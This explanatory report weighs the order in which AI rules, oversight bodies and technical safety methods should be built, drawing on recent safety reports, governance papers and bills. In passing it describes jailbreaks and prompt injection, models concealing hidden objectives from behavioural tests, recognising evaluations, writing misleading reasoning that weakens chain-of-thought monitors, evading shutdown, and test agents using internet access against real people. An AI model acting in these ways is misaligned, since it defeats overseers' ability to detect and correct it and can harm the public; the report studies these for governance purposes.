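# When to build AI governance: ordering rules, oversight bodies and technical safety work

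## What has to be put in order, and why timing is hard

AI governance is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as their makers and users intend. Each depends on the other. A law against releasing dangerous models is hard to apply if nobody can tell which models are dangerous, and a safety method protects no one until developers adopt it. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and AI companies therefore have to choose whether to build the rules before the technical methods exist, afterwards, or at the same time.

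The choice is hardest for general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and software agents that perform many kinds of tasks. Developers cannot fully explain how these systems work internally, and businesses in many sectors already depend on them.

### Three kinds of work and three orders

Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes an AI system behave as intended or shows whether it does. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (explaining a system's outputs from its internal workings), evaluation and safeguards. A familiar safeguard is the filter that checks messages to a chatbot and blocks requests for bomb-making instructions.

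A governance mechanism is a rule, body or procedure that shapes what AI developers and users do. Examples include AI statutes and the acceptable-use policy that people agree to when they open a chatbot account.

Accountability mechanisms are governance mechanisms that make a person or company explain their conduct and face consequences for it. One example is a legally required audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether the chatbot's filter works as advertised and a regulator can fine the developer if it doesn't. Other examples are duties to report incidents and liability for damage.

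If technical solutions come first, researchers find methods that work and lawmakers then write rules around them, which avoids fixing the wrong method in law. If governance comes first, lawmakers impose duties and set up oversight bodies while the methods are still immature, so that some control exists in the meantime. The third option is to develop both together, with lawmakers revising the rules as methods improve and researchers working on the methods those rules will require.

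### What "after the technical solution" could mean

Waiting for a technical solution sounds like waiting for a date. Safety methods rarely arrive that way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe 17 kinds of technical safeguard and attach a limitation to every one. Their report is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated, and it makes no policy recommendations. Five of the safeguards give the flavour:

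| Safeguard | How it works | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Developers remove harmful material before training | Filtering errors, and cost at the scale of modern datasets |
| Adversarial training | Developers attack the model and train it to resist | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| Content filters | Software blocks harmful requests and outputs | Extra computing cost; some attacks get through |
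| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A monitor reads the model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans | The reasoning can mislead, especially if training rewards harmless-looking text |
| Formal verification | Researchers prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition | The proofs do not scale to large models |

Several of these methods improve gradually. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. Developers report that its success rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but was still relatively high at the end of that period. One crowdsourcing project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. No particular failure rate marks the problem as solved, so somebody has to decide what rate to accept.

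Other methods address only one risk. Removing virology papers from the training data, for example, may keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, but it will not stop the model from flattering its users. Bengio and colleagues find that data filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Some problems also have no purely technical solution. If a family that disagrees about euthanasia for a comatose relative asks a chatbot for advice, no training method will settle what the right answer is.

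Safety methods can also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

"After the technical solution" could mean after a method works in the laboratory, after it withstands determined attackers, after engineers can say how often it fails, or after most developers use it. These moments may be years apart, and each risk has its own set. For open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, the last two may never come, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Anyone who proposes waiting has to say which moment they mean, and for which risk.

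### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The problem of when to control a technology predates AI. David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. On this account, people can change a technology early on but don't yet know its harms, and by the time they do, controlling it has become expensive and slow.

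His example was the car. In 1908 designers could easily change it, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, recalls a British Royal Commission that studied the risks of motor vehicles in 1906 and considered the dust they threw up to be the main one. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

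Controlling a technology late is expensive because technologies become interdependent, so changing one means changing many. It is also politically difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control.

Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was futile. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes are quick and cheap to detect and cheap to undo. Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and choosing how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from petrol cars, let alone the damage it would do. Croy instead rejects the assumption that knowledge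 is either absent or too late. He argues that the consequences of most technologies can be predicted to varying degrees. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908.

This reply suits AI fairly well, since AI does not fit neatly into either half of the dilemma. Knowledge of its harms is partial. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media, but the evidence on risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Control is also partial. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI by early 2026, and a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so repairing a fault after deployment disrupts the people who rely on it. Some choices already cannot be corrected. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published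 them, so by Collingridge's test publication is about the least correctable decision a developer can make.

The pacing problem is a related difficulty. Technology can change exponentially, as Chesterman puts it, while legal and social systems tend to change incrementally. Either problem can occur without the other. A parliament with perfect foresight would still have a pacing problem if its procedure were very slow, and even the power to pass a law overnight would not have helped a parliament in 1908 know which law to pass.

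The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power when the model answers, so the amount used in training has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

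China's internet regulator issued rules for "deep synthesis" services on 25 November 2022, requiring that synthetic content be disclosed and labelled (Neuillé, 2025, *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*). OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The regulator then issued new rules for "generative AI", which took effect on 15 August 2023. Neuillé treats the episode as a striking example of how quickly rules can become obsolete. The dates also support a milder reading, because the regulator updated its rules in under nine months, which is fast for any government and close to the quick correction that Collingridge recommended.

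### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call these difficulties, as they apply to general-purpose AI, the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about the risks, and about which countermeasures work, comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. Collingridge's concern was that technology becomes harder to change over time. Bad rules can too, so acting early carries its own risk of lock-in.

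Evidence is scarce partly for scientific reasons. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models, so a standard test would have missed the change. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

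The rest of the shortage exists because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. They know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. They sometimes have good reasons for withholding this information, such as security or the protection of intellectual property. Waiting will not make it public, but China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that might, including transparency disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

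Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Users can sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The report's usual answer is to layer several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.

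Company risk management is even newer. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds that trigger action. They typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power, and no standardised external audit checks whether companies follow their frameworks. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that make some of these practices mandatory, but the laws are too recent for anyone to measure their effect.

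Developers have already faced this dilemma. In 2025 several of them tested new models and could neither confirm nor rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. That may have been sensible, but outsiders had little means of judging, because there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

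The report covers evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came to much the same view in its *Preliminary Report*. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities, and it adds that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The two assessments are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the earlier report, and the journalist Maria Ressa issued a message together when the panel's report was released.

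### What a planner has to do

To set the order, a planner first lists the methods or measurements that must exist before each governance mechanism can work. An audit of whether a company followed its own written procedures needs access to records and staff, whereas an audit of whether its model is safe needs a test that predicts the model's behaviour. The planner then decides whether each mechanism should wait, and what it should wait for.

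The rules that need no technical solution come next. Many of these are process rules, which govern how developers work, rather than substantive rules on what they may build or release. The planner attaches a condition or a date to the remaining rules. A duty can take effect when a model reaches a stated capability, or on a fixed day whether or not the technical standards are ready. While alignment remains unsolved, engineers can still measure and reduce the failures of systems already in use, and they will need to work with lawyers and policy staff if the results are to inform rules. The planner also has to set up the bodies that check and enforce the rules, and allow time to recruit people who can do the work.

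## Finding out which mechanisms depend on unfinished technical work

A governance mechanism's technical prerequisites are the methods and measurements it needs. Lawmakers seldom list them in a rule, so a planner has to work them out. The simplest way is to start with what somebody has to establish for the mechanism to work. The planner can then ask who has to establish it, what they would need to see, what method would turn that into an answer, and whether the method would still work if the developer wanted to hide the answer.

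### From a rule back to its prerequisites

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) must notify the European Commission, because the law presumes that such a model could pose a systemic risk. The Commission needs only a form and somebody to read it to receive notifications, but catching a developer that sends nothing depends on unfinished technical work, because it requires a way to recognise a large training run from outside. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, found that no such method existed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU, the UK nor the US had an independent way to check the figures developers report.

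Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, offer a fuller checklist. They sort the missing tools by what an overseer wants to be able to do, and list six such "capacities":

- assess a system
- gain access to it
- verify claims about it
- secure it against theft and tampering
- turn principles into concrete requirements
- monitor the field as a whole

They then ask whether the tool applies to the data, the computing power, the model or its deployment. Each combination has its own unsolved problems. Assessing computing power, for example, includes working out from the behaviour of a group of chips whether they are training a model. Verification at the deployment stage includes recognising AI-generated content.

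They leave out research that makes AI systems themselves safer. Many governance mechanisms instead need tools for overseers, although "technical solution" tends to bring alignment to mind. An inspector could confirm where a chip is, or how long it has been running, even if nobody had made any progress on alignment. Planners therefore don't need to wait for alignment before starting on those mechanisms.

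The checklist's compilers point out its limits. Many of the tools are hypothetical. Some conflict with each other. For example, giving outside researchers wide access to a model makes it harder to protect from theft. Hardware that lets a government monitor large training runs could also let it spy on people with legitimate uses for the same chips. Solving every problem on the list would still leave questions that can't be answered with tools, such as which countries get a say.

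### OpenAI's blueprint and its missing parts

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law on frontier AI. The company proposed that Congress build on three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, and then override state laws that cover the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would evaluate the most capable models before release.

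Later that month Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, marked up the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Khan's main criticism is that it looks like a list of obligations but is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Those that Khan names include:

- agreed methods for evaluating severe risks, among them cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones
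- measures of loss of control and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI
- definitions of "severe risk" and "critical safety incident"
- certified assessors, and common standards for their audits
- expert staff, classified computing and security clearances at CAISI

Khan regards the measurements as most important, because evaluations, transparency reports, thresholds and audits all depend on them. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

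Khan sees a danger in overriding state laws first. Congress could do that with a single vote, but the measurements and the assessors would take years to build. During those years, California's law, which is already in force with its own penalties, would be gone, and the federal system could not yet replace it.

"Unstated" is a little harsh, because OpenAI does write that CAISI should acquire enough expertise and capacity before its evaluations become compulsory. OpenAI also proposes to override state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But "in place" could mean that Congress has enacted the framework or that CAISI can run it, and Khan's gap is the time between the two.

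Khan also identifies parts that could start quickly. Companies already publish safety frameworks and transparency reports that could serve as templates. Whistleblower protections could be modeled on laws from other fields, and the government already runs export controls on chips.

### Eleven mechanisms in four groups

Tracing common mechanisms back in this way gives four groups.

| What the group needs | Mechanism | What must exist first | State in December 2026 |
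|---|---|---|---|
| No new science | Registration of developers and models | A legal definition of who must register | Ready |
| | Whistleblower protection | A definition of protected disclosures | Ready; California has a version in law |
| | Transparency reports | A list of required contents | Ready; templates exist |
| | Incident reporting | A definition of a reportable incident | Workable, except for open-weight models that developers cannot observe |
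| Valid measurement | Severe-risk evaluations | Tests that predict behaviour after release | Partial; no agreed measure of loss of control |
| | Audit of whether a model is safe | Access, qualified auditors, valid tests and a pass mark | Partial for narrow claims, missing for hidden objectives |
| | Ban on government use of unevaluated models | A recognised evaluation | Legal power exists, the evaluation does not |
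| Verification tools | Checks on the computing power developers report | Ways to identify and measure training runs | Works with cooperative cloud companies only |
| | Treaty limits on training | The same, plus ways to find hidden data centres | Partial; small sites are hard to find |
| Proven safeguards | Approval only on proof of safety | Safeguards with a known and acceptable failure rate | Missing |
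| | Permission to run autonomous agents if monitors can catch misbehaviour | Monitors that stay reliable as models improve | Partial and weakening |

The mechanisms in the first group still require legal work. A whistleblower who sues over a dismissal has to show that the law covered the disclosure, and if the statute protects reports of "severe risk" without defining the term, the court has to decide whether it did. But lawyers can write a definition without waiting for technical research.

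For the other groups, the 2024 position paper gives a baseline for judging which gaps have closed. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a survey of research up to April 2026, reports that technical AI governance has grown rapidly but unevenly, and the individual gaps support this.

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues pointed out that many risks had no evaluations, and that nobody could be sure how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. More organisations now test models before release, by voluntary agreement with developers, but there has been less progress in what those tests can establish. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing a model's behaviour can show that it has a capability,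 or put bounds on its bias, but cannot show that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during a test produces the same results as a model that never had one. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* was still calling for better tools to measure safety.

Verification tools are further developed, at least for checking companies that cooperate. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records that reveal large jobs, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work. Meters built into chips, which would count operations directly, have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop them and that the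 new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to collect raw evidence of how an AI computing cluster is used, based on what goes into and comes out of it, when the two sides share no processor that both trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recorded jobs were the declared ones, and whether an agreement allowed them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar pattern in tools that govern models in use after training. Many of these tools are ready for ordinary threats, but few would withstand a sophisticated adversary or allow an independent audit. That may be enough for domestic regulation of large, visible companies, but rival states checking a treaty would need more.

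Safeguards have improved too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* covers tests published in December 2025. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Lawmakers can reasonably require such safeguards, but they cannot treat them as proof of safety, because the testers could still bypass every system they tried.

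The wording of an approval rule therefore decides which group it belongs to. A rule that lets the regulator block models that fail a test needs a good test, while a rule that makes the regulator block every model until its developer proves it safe needs safeguards that nobody has yet. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a regime of the first sort, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail.

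Two of the gaps from 2024 involve political decisions as well as technical work. The AI Act calls for training data with appropriate statistical properties and attention to bias, but there is no accepted technical definition of fairness, and choosing one is partly a political decision. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests that no one yet knew how to run reliably. That gap disappeared in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

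### A third-party audit traced back

Suppose a legislature wants an outside auditor to certify each year that a company's chatbot will not help a novice make a biological weapon. Tracing the technical work this audit depends on starts with the auditor's verdict, because that is where the audit ends.

An auditor needs a pass mark to reach a verdict. Company safety frameworks typically don't specify one, so somebody with political authority has to choose it. Suppose the legislature allows at most one harmful answer per 10,000 dangerous requests. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, the auditor needs about 30,000 independent test requests without a failure. The test requests must also resemble those real users would send, but a determined attacker will send different ones.

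The pass mark is only as reliable as the test behind it. An auditor can at least observe whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If the legislature also wants a certificate that the model has no hidden objective, observing its behaviour will not be enough. Researchers have tried to detect such things with linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is promising, but one study of constructed scenarios cannot establish how well the probes would work on a new model in ordinary use.

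Some tests are also dangerous to run. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. If a law had required an audit that depended on those tests during the pause, the auditor would have had to delay the audit or leave out the tests.

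Tests need qualified people to run them, and Khan finds that few people are qualified to audit frontier AI. He notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would certify auditors and help build the profession, while each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Since the United States has only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that government staff could do the audits instead, perhaps sooner and more independently. But the shortage would remain, because the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

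Finally, auditors need access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier audit as one based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and finds that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. When assessors see more, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. Seth and Sankarapu rate how closely the access that seven laws and frameworks presuppose matches the access that independent testers routinely get. None of the seven matches fully. Singapore's testing framework comes closest, because many of its claims concern behaviour that outsiders can observe. California's law matches worst, because it deals with catastrophic risks that outsiders can't check without seeing inside the model. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on voluntary access agreements from 2024 and 2025.

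The probes show how the prerequisites depend on each other. A method for finding hidden objectives may already exist in some form, but an outside auditor cannot use it without access to the model's internals. Giving auditors that access without making the model easier to steal is one of the open problems in Reuel and Bucknall's catalogue.

The audit OpenAI proposes, which checks whether a company followed its own published safety framework, could start much sooner because it doesn't require testing the model and the framework is the standard for passing. But a company with a poor framework can pass. Readers may also mistake the result for a certificate that the model is safe, so the legislature should specify in the law what the auditor's signature covers.

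### When each side waits for the other

Prerequisites can become circular. Lawmakers hesitate to require a test that does not exist, and without a requirement nobody invests in developing one. The EU had a related problem with its AI Act, which relied on technical standards that had not yet been drafted. Access to model internals may be becoming circular too, because regulators have little reason to demand it for unproven methods, and outsiders need it to prove that the methods work.

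Seth and Sankarapu suspect that this kind of gap sustains itself. Behavioural tests are quick and convenient, companies want to release products, and governments want their industries to compete. Once one law accepts behavioural tests as sufficient evidence, later drafters are likely to copy it, and demand for better evidence stays low. They consider this plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

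Waiting can also mean missing a temporary opportunity. Hardware controls are practical today because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Ansari argues that this opportunity is shrinking and will last about as long as it takes to develop and spread the missing tools. If governments commission the tools only after signing a treaty, the tools may arrive too late to be useful.

One side can break this circular dependence by moving before the other is ready. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on good practice without imposing requirements. This work could later inform formal standards. The approach spares lawmakers from writing untested methods into law, but it depends on companies choosing to take part. Seth and Sankarapu would extend the voluntary agreements that already let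 outsiders test models before release, so that testers could also try probes and compare a model's internals before and after training. A government could also pay directly for what is missing. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, and Khan points out that these grants belong near the start of any realistic timetable, since audits cannot begin without assessors.

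### When a prerequisite erodes

A planner may build a rule on a method that works now but later stops working. The clearest current case is chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described this as a unique opportunity for safety, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change, and concluded that its foundations would probably erode without intervention.

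By December, the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models had shown that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. OpenAI's researchers had reached a compatible conclusion a month earlier in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied two indirect indicators: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. The researchers call the indicators imperfect, but together the results suggest that as models grow more capable, they will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

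This affects governance because OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator who accepted such an argument for one model could not assume that it holds for the next. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI which nobody can monitor also undermines accountability. Even incident reporting, which needs no new science to set up, is less useful if investigators cannot work out why an agent acted as it did.

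Limits on computing power can also become less effective over time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals for international agreements and ask what happens as developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. An agreement would then have to cover smaller data centres. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and located facilities that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, which is easier than finding the building they are in.

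Tracking new chips from the factory is more reliable than detecting hidden data centres, because very few factories make the chips and the method does not depend on the size of the data centre. Inspectors may later have to find any chips that leave a factory untracked, so a government that expects to want a treaty has a reason to start tracking before it has worked out how to detect hidden sites.

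If a rule depends on a method of this kind, the planner needs to schedule new tests of the method and decide in advance what happens if it fails. For example, a regulator that lets a company run AI agents because monitors can read their reasoning might require the company to restrict what the agents can do once the monitors start missing too much.

### Tying policy to technical milestones

A government can also write the prerequisite into the policy, so that a duty begins once researchers reach a technical milestone. One possible milestone is a trustworthy measure of how dangerous a model's capabilities are, which would let lawmakers regulate by capability instead of by computing power. Another is a reliable way to tell whether a model is trying to deceive its testers, which would let lawmakers extend audits to hidden objectives.

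Tying rules to technical milestones means that no company has to comply with a test that nobody can run, and it gives researchers a clear target. But most methods improve gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which to announce success. Legislatures also react slowly, and a plan that works tolerably under many conditions may serve them better than one they have to switch at the right moment. Researchers can also reach a milestone and later find that they no longer meet it, as in the two cases of erosion.

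OpenAI's blueprint contains a milestone of this sort, but it is too vague. CAISI's evaluations would become compulsory once it has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The blueprint gives no measure of "sufficient" and names nobody to judge it. It would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish evaluating it in time. Khan observes that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI is most overloaded.

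A usable milestone would be more specific. A law might, for instance, require audits to cover deception once a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers, with no more than 1% false alarms, on models the detector's makers have never seen. An institute independent of the developers would test the detector and repeat the test for each new generation of models, and the requirement would lapse if the detector no longer passed.

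## Deciding whether to wait for technical solutions

If a governance mechanism depends on a method that does not exist yet, a planner has to decide whether to wait for it. The choice depends partly on factual questions, such as how much a month of research improves safety and whether people can undo a harmful decision. Economists have recently built models of AI regulation around these questions.

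### The case for technical solutions first

Lawmakers who act early may require the wrong method. Suppose a legislature had required every developer in 2025 to have a monitor read its models' written reasoning. Developers would have hired staff and bought software to comply. As the reasoning became a weaker guide to what models were doing, the law would still have required the monitoring, leaving developers less money for a better method.

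An early rule can also give false assurance. If a diagnostic model has passed a government test, a hospital may skip its own trial. If the test is poor, patients would have been safer without it, because the hospital would have been more careful.

Legal uncertainty can also slow useful research. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. A liability rule for AI might similarly delay new safety methods along with other inventions.

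These objections are strongest against rules that name a method or certify a result, and weaker against a duty to report incidents, which does neither. The evidence on innovation is also mixed. Gans mentions research from other fields where concern about harm led companies to develop technologies that reduce the risk.

Waiting can also close off options. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs drove the early choices of technology and the industry kept to them, although other designs might have been safer or more efficient. Market pressure may similarly concentrate AI development on a few architectures. By the time a harm appears, there may be no safer design to switch to. Gans suggests that governments fund neglected architectures now.

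### The case for governance first

Competition can keep developers from using safety methods that already work. A thorough filter, for example, can make a chatbot slower and more expensive to run, so a company that installs one may lose customers to competitors that don't.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells an AI model to firms that build products on it. The provider may invest less in safety than is best for the industry as a whole. The firms would then be willing to pay it to invest more, but only if they acted together.

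Laboratory evidence supports the worry about competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also considered their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how far a real company would go, but the result suggests that competition can undermine safety even when nobody underestimates the risk.

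Industries also become harder to regulate as they grow, as Collingridge argued. Winter and Bullock conclude in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep regulatory options open. For instance, a government might hire experts and pass enabling laws before it knows which powers it will need.

The main objection is that governance can't replace a missing technical method. A regulator can block a model's release, but that does not make the model safe. Rules may also achieve less than they appear to. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a legal minimum changes nothing if it is no higher than the level of safety firms already choose, and if the law makes the provider invest more, the firms that use its model invest less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions another criticism, that government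 intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

### A proposed ban on superintelligence

One bill in the US Congress would restrict AI development before any of the missing safety methods are ready. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems.

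People sometimes call for a ban on superintelligence until somebody shows that it is safe. The bill is stricter because its ban, unlike its pause, has no built-in end. A developer could not lift the ban by proving that its system was safe, although a later Congress could repeal the law.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and systems that people could easily modify to match human performance. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

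The argument for acting first is that people who lost control of a superintelligent system might never regain it, so they could not correct the mistake. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

But even a ban depends on technical work. The department would need a test that shows when a model has reached human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a way to find developers who train models in secret. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands, but researchers can't yet remove such capabilities reliably. Other countries could continue development, so the sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

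The pause would end once the department was running and had clear rules and a review process. The department could meet that condition with a weak review process, so the value of its approval would still depend on the quality of the tests. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The case for developing both together

Researchers and regulators can each supply what the other lacks. A law that requires incident reports gives engineers records of real failures. Engineers can use these records to design a test, and a later law can require developers to pass it. Regulators can also obtain access to models that outside researchers could not get by asking, and researchers can tell regulators which rules can already be enforced.

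In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) support a broad version of this approach. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They therefore want serious reform of institutions, meaning the established ways of organising knowledge, work and governance.

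Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They would study how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, including by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Some people instead expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and others treat them as fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of several defences against AI risks, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can quickly restore its records after a cyberattack is better protected whichever AI model the attacker used. This matters because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making some models safe will not protect people from the rest. Institutions can start building resilience before researchers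 solve alignment.

Resilience helps less against a catastrophe that society can't recover from, which is what supporters of a ban fear. The essay also doesn't test how much harm resilience would prevent, because it is a statement of outlook written to launch a research organisation called STABL.

Joint development has practical drawbacks too. Companies have to follow rules that keep changing. Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, and those who do have less time for research when they are drafting rules. Working jointly can also become an excuse for delay if neither side has a deadline.

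### Adopting AI gradually while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to the new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it proves to have harmful uses across many sectors and some that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people become more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

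A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. At first, only the sectors with the least potential for damage meet this condition. Others follow as the probability of a disaster falls. Adoption should therefore be gradual and, under reasonable conditions, slow at first and faster later.

In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The annual damage in a sector is one to five times the sector's output. Under these assumptions, the probability of a disaster is still about 8% after 20 years without one.

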